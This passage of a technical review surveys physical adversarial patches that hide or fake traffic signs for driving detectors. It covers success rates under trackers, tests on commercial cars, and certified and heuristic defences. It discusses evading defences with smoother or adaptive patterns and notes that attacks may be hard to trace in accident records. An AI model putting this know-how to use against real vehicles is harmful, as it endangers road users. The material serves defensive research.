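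To check the model, they printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including three traffic signs. They photographed each object about 305 times and compared the photos with the model's pictures from the same camera positions. They also tested a flat overlay, which warps the patch to fit each view and pastes it onto the picture, much as expectation over transformation does. The table shows how often each version made an image classifier output the attacker's label.

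| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All pictures | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between AdvScene and the printed patches. That figure compares only the two overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, which covers nearly all of a car's approach to a sign, AdvScene considerably overestimated the attack's success. The flat overlay was most clearly wrong at steep angles close to the object, where it predicted 60% success for a patch that almost never worked.

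The main tests used 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. For each scene, the program produced 2,457 pictures by changing nine camera settings, such as distance, height and zoom. Yuan and Zhang tested the hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer detector, and subtracted the objects that each detector missed without a patch.

The patches worked best near the view they were designed for. In street scenes, their effect weakened faster and unevenly as the view changed, because a car always passes a roadside sign on the same side. The two detectors differed in which changes of view weakened the attack, so success from one viewpoint is weak evidence of how another detector will respond along the whole approach.

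In tests on classifiers, a patch trained without random transformations rarely worked except near its original view. Training with changes of angle, size and perspective made the patch work across a considerably wider range of views, but training with only blur and noise had almost no effect.

All of these patches were on the target, so the tests don't cover the changes in alignment between patch and target that may have made the ground strips around parked cars less effective.

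### Why missing half the frames may not be enough

Driving systems usually pass the detector's output to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. If the detector briefly misses a sign, the tracker keeps it.

Huang and colleagues' printed patch made their detector miss the stop sign in about 52% of frames. If every frame were independent, the probability of missing the sign throughout a given run of ten frames would be

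0.52¹⁰ ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%

A run of ten misses could start at many points in a 100-frame approach, so the chance of at least one such run is about 6%.

The number of misses in a row an attack needs depends on the tracker. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several systems. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If frames are independent, the chance of missing all six frames in a given run is 2%, and the 40 misses in a row that another tracker requires would practically never happen.

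But real misses are correlated. Neighbouring frames show the sign at almost the same size and angle and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose the detector still misses 52% of frames overall, but after each miss it has a 95% chance of missing the next frame too. The probability of missing a given run of ten is then

0.52 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

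This is more than 200 times the first estimate, even though the share of missed frames is the same. The average alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a tracker would lose the sign.

### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether known attacks would make a complete driving system run a stop sign. They printed altered signs, placed them beside a road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured the detection rate mostly in 5-metre steps, and a simulator discarded detections at random to match those rates. A tracker, an Apollo-based planner and standard control software used the remaining detections to drive a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

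The attacks included one from Eykholt's group, one from Zhao's group, and a 2022 attack by Jia, Lu and colleagues. None made the car cross the stop line in any run, although the detectors missed up to 71.2% of the altered signs on average across the distances. For example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. YOLOv3 still detected the sign with Zhao's pattern in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign early enough for the car to stop.

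The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack. It comes from Eykholt's pattern on YOLOv2 and includes distances at which YOLOv2 could not detect a clean sign either. By the same measure, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign about 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. That size, s, is inversely proportional to the sign's distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 30 pixels wide as near 60. Earlier attacks gave all sizes equal weight in training. The redesigned attacks weight sizes by how often the camera records them, and concentrate on distances at which the detector can find an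 unattacked sign and the car can still stop.

The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign with the redesigned patterns, out of ten trials each. A dash marks speeds that the researchers excluded because the car did not always stop even for a clean sign.

| Original attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
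| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks scored zero in all six cases, but this did not show that the driving system was safe. The zeros also depended on how hard the car could brake. In further tests at 35 mph, with the car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. At 6.0 metres per second squared, it caused none with either setting. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the braking rate, so the car needs about 36 metres to stop at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, where detection is less reliable.

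The simulation may also underestimate these attacks because it discards detections at random, as if the frames within each distance band were independent. Real misses could come in longer runs and make the tracker lose the sign more often. The redesigned attacks used white-box access to the detector, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on a real car.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

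Attackers usually cannot examine the software in a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered signs consistently fooled one such car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well such results apply to other cars. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. Wang's team used the same three research groups' attacks to design the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping they would also fool the cars.

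An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs, so 12 of the combinations used stop signs and 18 used speed-limit signs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models.

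The researchers also found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after they were hidden. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. The three cars responded as though the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position.

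Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection can be enough for the car to store it. It makes creating a false sign easier for the same reason. Wang and colleagues estimate the two success rates as

hiding = Π_i f_i^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(m/n)

m = d / (v · t)

Here f_i is the attack's success rate per frame on stretch i of the road, n is the number of stretches, and Π_i multiplies the terms for all stretches. The number of chances to store the sign, m, depends on the distance d from which the detector can find it, the car's speed v and the time t needed to store it. If d is 30 metres, v is 12 metres per second and t is half a second, m is 5. An attack that works in half the frames on every stretch would then hide a sign 3% of the time but create a false one 97% of the time.

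Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed signs outdoors, with white-box access to the detectors. Eykholt's hiding attack had a success rate of 56.8% per frame but an estimated 6.6% for the whole approach. Zhao's hiding attack had rates of 87.1% and 45.1%, and Zhao's appearing attack reached an estimated 87.6% for the whole approach. The nested design described earlier mattered less over the whole approach. Adding it to Eykholt's appearing attack raised success per frame by 22 percentage points on average, but the estimate for the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

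The formulas are rough because they treat different stretches of road as independent, which probably makes hiding the sign look harder than it is. They also use the success rate per frame as the chance of hiding the sign for a whole stretch. This may make hiding it look easier than it is, since a few detections within the stretch could be enough for the driving system to store the sign.

Memory does not explain all the failed attacks on the cars, because the one car without memory displayed the sign in every attack run, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. The patterns may have transferred poorly. The low test speed also helped the cars, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph and 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

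### What this means for external patches

Both studies put patterns on the sign or replaced its surface, so neither tested an external patch, but their results suggest how one would fare. In Lin and colleagues' nine-second simulated drive, the detector missed the sign mostly in the last five seconds. A car that remembers signs would probably have stored it before then, since one second was enough in the commercial cars. To hide a sign from such a car, a signboard must work from the moment the detector could first find the sign, when the board also looks small.

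An external patch must also stay in view throughout the approach. If a passing van covers the patch for a second but leaves the stop sign visible, the car may detect the sign and store it in memory.

A false sign needs much less time to work. This is consistent with the Tesla's response to signs shown briefly on a digital billboard, though the billboard showed ordinary pictures of signs rather than optimised patterns.

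*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a closer test of an optimised external patch. Researchers mounted a screen on a robot car and displayed a changing pattern that made another vehicle's detector misclassify an unaltered traffic sign. The attack did not hide the sign from the detector, but it shows that an external pattern can affect a detector on a physical driving platform.

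### Newer tests of vehicles and planners

Recent work increasingly targets models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches shown on a phone screen against a physical vehicle programmed to go straight. Switching patches made the vehicle steer left, straight or right without having to hide any object, and it followed the whole planned sequence in both test environments.

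*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners using recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases in which the car would have too little time before a crash on its current course rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In one drive examined separately, the patches led mainly to frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. These tests measure the planned path, which is closer to a car's behaviour than a missed detection is, but they don't show whether the patches would still work when printed and filmed on a real road.

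### Malicious use on public roads

Researchers ran all of these trials, so the results don't show whether anyone has used such a pattern maliciously on a public road. An attack could also be hard to recognise in accident records, because a car that misses a stop sign behaves the same way whether the cause is a pattern or an ordinary detection error. If someone removed a printed board before investigators arrived, the investigators would need the car's footage to run the comparison described earlier, with and without the pattern.

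## What defends a detector against patches outside the object?

Defences against adversarial patches mostly cover the patch, blur it or train the detector to recognise objects despite it. Covering should work better when the patch is outside the object, because a mask over a board below a stop sign can leave the whole sign visible, while a mask over a patch on the sign hides part of it. Saha and colleagues trained a detector to rely less on context, an approach also aimed at patches outside the object. Training with patches placed on objects may help less, because the training images then contain no strong pattern beside the object.

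### An alarm for missing objects

Some defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. These defences are measured by certified recall, the share of real objects that the proof covers. An object does not count if a patch might succeed in even one permitted position.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first general defence with a proof of robustness against hiding attacks. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a 33-by-33-pixel square, so a patch cannot influence features far from it. In an image 416 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can alter about 64 of the network's 2,304 feature positions.

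The program compares the two outputs. If the second network finds a cluster of evidence for an object where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alert. If only the detector reports an object, the system accepts the detector's result, because the second network misses many objects.

The proof depends on a rule that evidence for an object can never fall below zero, so an attacker can at most reduce the evidence within the patch's reach to zero. For every permitted patch position, the program sets that evidence to zero and checks whether enough remains elsewhere to form a cluster on the object. If enough remains in every case, any patch that hides the object from the detector will set off the alert.

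On KITTI's street scenes, with YOLOv4 as the detector, certified recall was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for patches close to it and 2.1% for patches over it. Even a perfect detector would have raised recall for far patches only to 32.0%, so the second network is the main limit. The system also raised false alerts on 1.7% of clean images, which would average one every two seconds at 30 frames per second.

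### Masking part of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a second network and for alerts. The program draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side, producing 120 masked images in all. The program doesn't need to locate the patch, because some of the masks should cover it completely.

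Suppose an image is 1,240 pixels wide and high, so the lines are 40 pixels apart. A stop sign occupies rows 600 to 700 and the same columns. The result depends on where the patch is:

- **Far below the sign, in rows 900 to 1,000.** The line at row 720 separates the two. Masking everything below it removes the patch and leaves the whole sign.
- **Just below the sign, in rows 710 to 810.** The line at row 720 now cuts through the patch, so the program has to rely on the line at row 680. Masking everything below that line leaves the top 80% of the sign.
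- **In the centre of the sign, 40 pixels wide.** Any mask that covers the whole patch leaves at most a fifth of the sign.

ObjectSeeker cannot guarantee detection of a sign with an adversarial border, even though the border covers none of the sign. The border surrounds the sign, so any mask of this kind that covers the whole border also covers the sign. Lian and colleagues' patterned backgrounds have the same problem. Xiang and colleagues tested squares and solid rectangles, which do not have this problem.

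### Merging the boxes and deriving the guarantee

The detector may find the same sign in dozens of the masked images, often with a box around only part of it. Reporting all these boxes would sharply lower precision, so the program also runs the detector on the original image. It deletes a box from a masked image if a box from the original has the same label and covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that contains them all.

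An attacker who knows this rule might try to create a box in the original image that deletes a correct one. But the new box would itself have to cover much of the object. If m is a box found after the patch has been masked and g is the object's true box, the final output must contain a box that covers more than this share of the object:

( τ · |m| − |m outside g| ) / |g|

The vertical bars denote area, and τ is the 60% limit. In the example with the patch just below the sign, suppose the detector draws m exactly around the visible part. The area of m is 8,000 pixels and the sign's is 10,000, so the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 8,000 / 10,000, or 48%. If nothing deletes m, merging can only enlarge it. To certify an object, the program checks that every permitted patch position leaves at least one box whose guaranteed share is above a chosen minimum.

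In the main tests, that minimum was zero, so a box that overlapped any part of the object was enough. Even a box around the entire image would satisfy the guarantee. Such a box might make a car stop for a sign, but it would not show where a pedestrian is. Xiang and colleagues also tested a stricter version for distant patches, which required an IoU above 0.5. With YOLOR, a one-stage detector, certified recall under this requirement was 48.3% on Pascal VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

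### Certified recall by patch position

The main tests used a square patch covering 1% of the image. Patches counted as far if they were more than about 10% of the image's size from the object, so a signboard would usually count as close. The table gives certified recall in percent for YOLOR. DetectorGuard doesn't guarantee the object's label, so the fairest comparison is with the version of ObjectSeeker that doesn't either.

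| Defence and dataset | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker with label, VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| ObjectSeeker without label, VOC | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker with label, COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ObjectSeeker without label, COCO | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Both defences protect far more objects when the patch is off the target. The researchers set the confidence thresholds so that each system found 80% of the objects in clean VOC photographs and 60% in COCO. Those percentages are better reference points for the results than 100%. The figures for patches over the object are low partly because the patch can completely cover small objects. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch.

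The gap between 58.9% and 80% for distant patches likely arises in part because the program requires higher confidence for boxes in masked images, at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC. Loss of context may also contribute, since the masks black out much of the scene around the object. Masks covering the object cannot explain the gap, because some mask always removes a distant patch and leaves the object whole.

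Enlarging a patch outside the object often strengthens the attack, but it hardly helps against ObjectSeeker. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and close patches but fell for patches over the object. Stretching a 1% patch from a square into a strip 16 times as long as it was wide also made almost no difference when the patch was outside the object.

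A second patch is a greater problem. With two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall was 51.7% for positions far from the object, 24.6% for positions close to it and 5.1% for positions over it. This test used 200 photographs and only a sample of the possible pairs of positions, so it does not prove protection against every pair.

### Speed, accuracy and false signs

ObjectSeeker reduced YOLOR's average precision on clean photographs from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. Its main drawback is the computation needed to run the detector 121 times per image. Using fewer lines makes it faster, but it then certifies fewer objects. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when ObjectSeeker is limited to less than about 20 times the detector's normal running time. DetectorGuard itself roughly doubles the running time on one graphics processor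 and adds almost no time on two. Xiang and colleagues report that eight processors made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster, and that further changes brought it to 25 frames per second on VOC.

Neither ObjectSeeker nor DetectorGuard is designed to stop false signs. ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image, and DetectorGuard accepts a box even if its second network finds no object there. A poster that the detector mistakes for a stop sign would therefore pass through both.

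### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. They usually take less computation than running a detector 121 times, but they come with no proof that they work, and they depend on finding the patch. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. PAD uses a large image-segmentation model to find regions that do not fit the scene. NAPGuard uses a detector trained to recognise patches.

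Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared these and eight other defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (August 2025). They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then applied each patch to photographs from COCO and from INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian pictures, to make 94,000 test images. The table gives the average precision for people, in percent, both as a mean over the attacks and detectors and as the lowest result for any combination of the two. It also includes NutNet, which uses a generative model to pick out areas unlike ordinary images.

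| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

The three best averages are almost equal, but the lowest results differ considerably. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well the detector finds the attacked object instead of how accurately the defence finds the patch.

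The hiding attacks they describe place the patch on the person, so these results do not show how well the defences handle a patch beside the target. One of their findings suggests a patch beside the target would be easier to handle. The defences located larger patches more accurately but recovered fewer people, probably because a larger patch covers more of the person. A larger signboard beside a stop sign would also be easier to find, but covering it would not hide any more of the stop sign.

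However, a defence trained on patches worn by pedestrians might not recognise one on a roadside board. An inaccurate mask could also extend from the board onto the sign. In a physical test with 30 printed patches and 540 phone pictures, PAD found the patches but often mistook people for patches too. Several defences that had done worse than PAD on digital images outperformed it in this test. LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches in the examples shown. The test covered distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, much shorter than a car's approach to a junction.

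### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack designs the patch to fool the detector and the defence together. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, these attacks got past many of the defences but had little effect on PAD. They credit PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate the gradients that show how to change the patch. This is weaker protection than a proof, because an attacker may be able to search without gradients, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues did with PatchBandit.

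LGS was easier to defeat because an attacker can make the pattern smoother. Many attackers do this anyway to keep the pattern effective after printing and filming, so a smooth signboard designed for the road may already be harder for LGS to find.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested ten defences of this general kind against adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. The undefended detector had an average precision of 37.3% with a patch on each person. LGS lowered this to 24.1%, while NAPGuard raised it to 47.0%. They describe SAC as the best of the ten, at 57.1%, but their table lists Jedi at 64.4%. None of the ten exceeded 6% against clothing covered entirely in an adversarial pattern.

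The certified defences look weak when the attacker does not adapt. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, with one patch per person, YOLOv3's average precision was 87.4% with NutNet and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. But NutNet's result applies to one known attack, whereas ObjectSeeker's certified recall holds for every pattern within the stated limits, so neither measure can replace the other.

### Natural-looking signboards

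Any defence that searches for strange textures will have difficulty with a signboard that looks like an ordinary advertisement. The closest evidence comes from natural-looking patches on people, such as a picture of a dog. Zheng and colleagues found that most defences barely improved detection against two attacks of this type. NAPGuard raised average precision by 7.8 and 2.8 points against those two attacks, compared with 23.8 to 42.6 points against three attacks with less natural patterns.

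These gains were small partly because the natural-looking patches were weak. Without a defence, average precision was already 73.5% and 71.2% with these patches, compared with 33.9% to 44.4% for the other three. With PAD, the detectors still did better against the natural-looking patches than against the others. A disguised patch may be hard to find but do less damage than an obvious one.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences failed because the natural-looking patches were unlike those they had been trained on. Researchers had often blamed a lack of fine, high-contrast detail in these patches, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in that detail. After they retrained NAPGuard on their own collection, it reached 85.4% and 85.7% against the two natural-looking attacks. Retraining also helped against two attacks left out of the training set, but unevenly. For one of them,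 average precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3% with SAC, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with another defence, Ad-YOLO.

A defence trained on disguised signboards would have to tell them apart from the many harmless boards beside a road. Covering an advertisement by mistake does little harm, but covering a real stop sign hides it from the detector, which is what the attacker wanted. ObjectSeeker avoids this problem because its masks do not depend on what the patch looks like.

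### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. At each step, a program computes an attack on the current detector and then adjusts the detector to withstand it:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over δ of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the detector's parameters, δ the attack, and L the detector's loss for the correct answer y.

PBCAT combines two kinds of attack in each training image. For about half of the objects, it places a square at random inside the object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and alters only the 32 where changes affect the loss most. In a box 100 pixels wide and high, the large square is 40 pixels wide, so the altered part covers 8% of the box. PBCAT also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. To save time, it uses the same calculation to update both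 the attack and the detector.

Under adaptive attack with a patch on each person, PBCAT raised Faster R-CNN's average precision for people from 37.3% to 77.6%. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing, it raised precision from 0.2% to 60.2% and from 0.3% to 56.4%. Accuracy on clean pedestrian photographs fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. PBCAT also helped two other detectors, though less consistently. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached 56.3% against the patch but only 16.8% against the first kind of clothing.

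Training with patches alone left average precision at 35.4% against the on-target patch, slightly below the undefended detector's, and adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8%. The noise is also the only part of the training that alters an object's surroundings. Li and colleagues included it partly because a real patch could appear anywhere in an image, but in the tests they reported, every attack was on the object.

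These results may not carry over to a signboard, because its colours are much stronger than the noise and the strong training patches always lie on objects. The training could also make the detector more vulnerable to external patches. If patches often make part of an object unreliable, the detector may learn to rely more on the surroundings, as *Auto-Context R-CNN* did deliberately to cope with covered objects. Testing the trained detector with a patch in the corner, as Saha and colleagues did, would show whether this happens.

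### Looking for strong contrast at several scales

In April 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a new way of finding patterns. Their program converts the image to grey and uses a wavelet transform, which measures brightness differences at several scales. At the finest scale, it takes each block of 2 by 2 pixels, with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and calculates three differences:

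(a + b − c − d) / 2, (a − b + c − d) / 2, (a − b − c + d) / 2

A block with 200 in both top pixels and 40 in both bottom ones gives 160, 0 and 0. A uniform block gives zero for all three. The program combines the three values into one measure of contrast, averages it over neighbouring blocks and marks the areas above a threshold. It then repeats the process on smaller versions of the image, where coarse blotches of colour stand out. Finally, it blurs every area marked at any scale and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

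The two parts are meant to handle both strong and faint patterns. A strong pattern should exceed the threshold, and one faint enough to stay below it should have little effect on the trained detector. Zhang and colleagues report that the combination improved average precision by 21.73% over earlier defences, even against attackers who knew the method. The attacks they describe use patches on people and patterned clothing, so the result does not show that the defence works against patches outside the object.

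Making a signboard smoother might get it past LGS, but not necessarily past this defence, which also examines coarse contrast. However, a real stop sign has white letters on a red background and a sharp outline, so if the threshold is low enough for the defence to mark the board, it may also mark the sign and blur its text. A test on road signs would need to measure how often this happens, including on signs with no patch nearby.

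### Checking against other evidence

Maps, lidar and earlier frames offer protection that doesn't depend on finding the patch or making the detector resist it. For example, a map can still show a stop sign that the camera's detector misses. However, the map could be out of date, and it would not include a temporary sign put up for roadworks. A car therefore cannot safely ignore every sign missing from its map, which makes maps better for revealing hidden signs than for ruling out false ones.

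Lidar measures the distance to surfaces with laser pulses. A printed pattern beside a pedestrian doesn't change the pedestrian's shape, so it should not hide the pedestrian from lidar. A stop sign is harder to confirm this way, because the car has to identify the sign's meaning as well as detect a flat panel. The cone in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* was shaped to evade both sensors, but that attack relies on changing the object's shape, which an external patch doesn't do.

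Earlier frames can also help, as they do in the commercial cars that remember signs. Xiang and Mittal expected that using several frames would strengthen their defence, but they left this to later work.

Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames of a video, which would reduce computation. If a car stores a sign after a brief detection, a few successful runs as it approaches the sign might be enough. The certified recall figures apply to single images, so they do not measure how often this would work over a whole approach.
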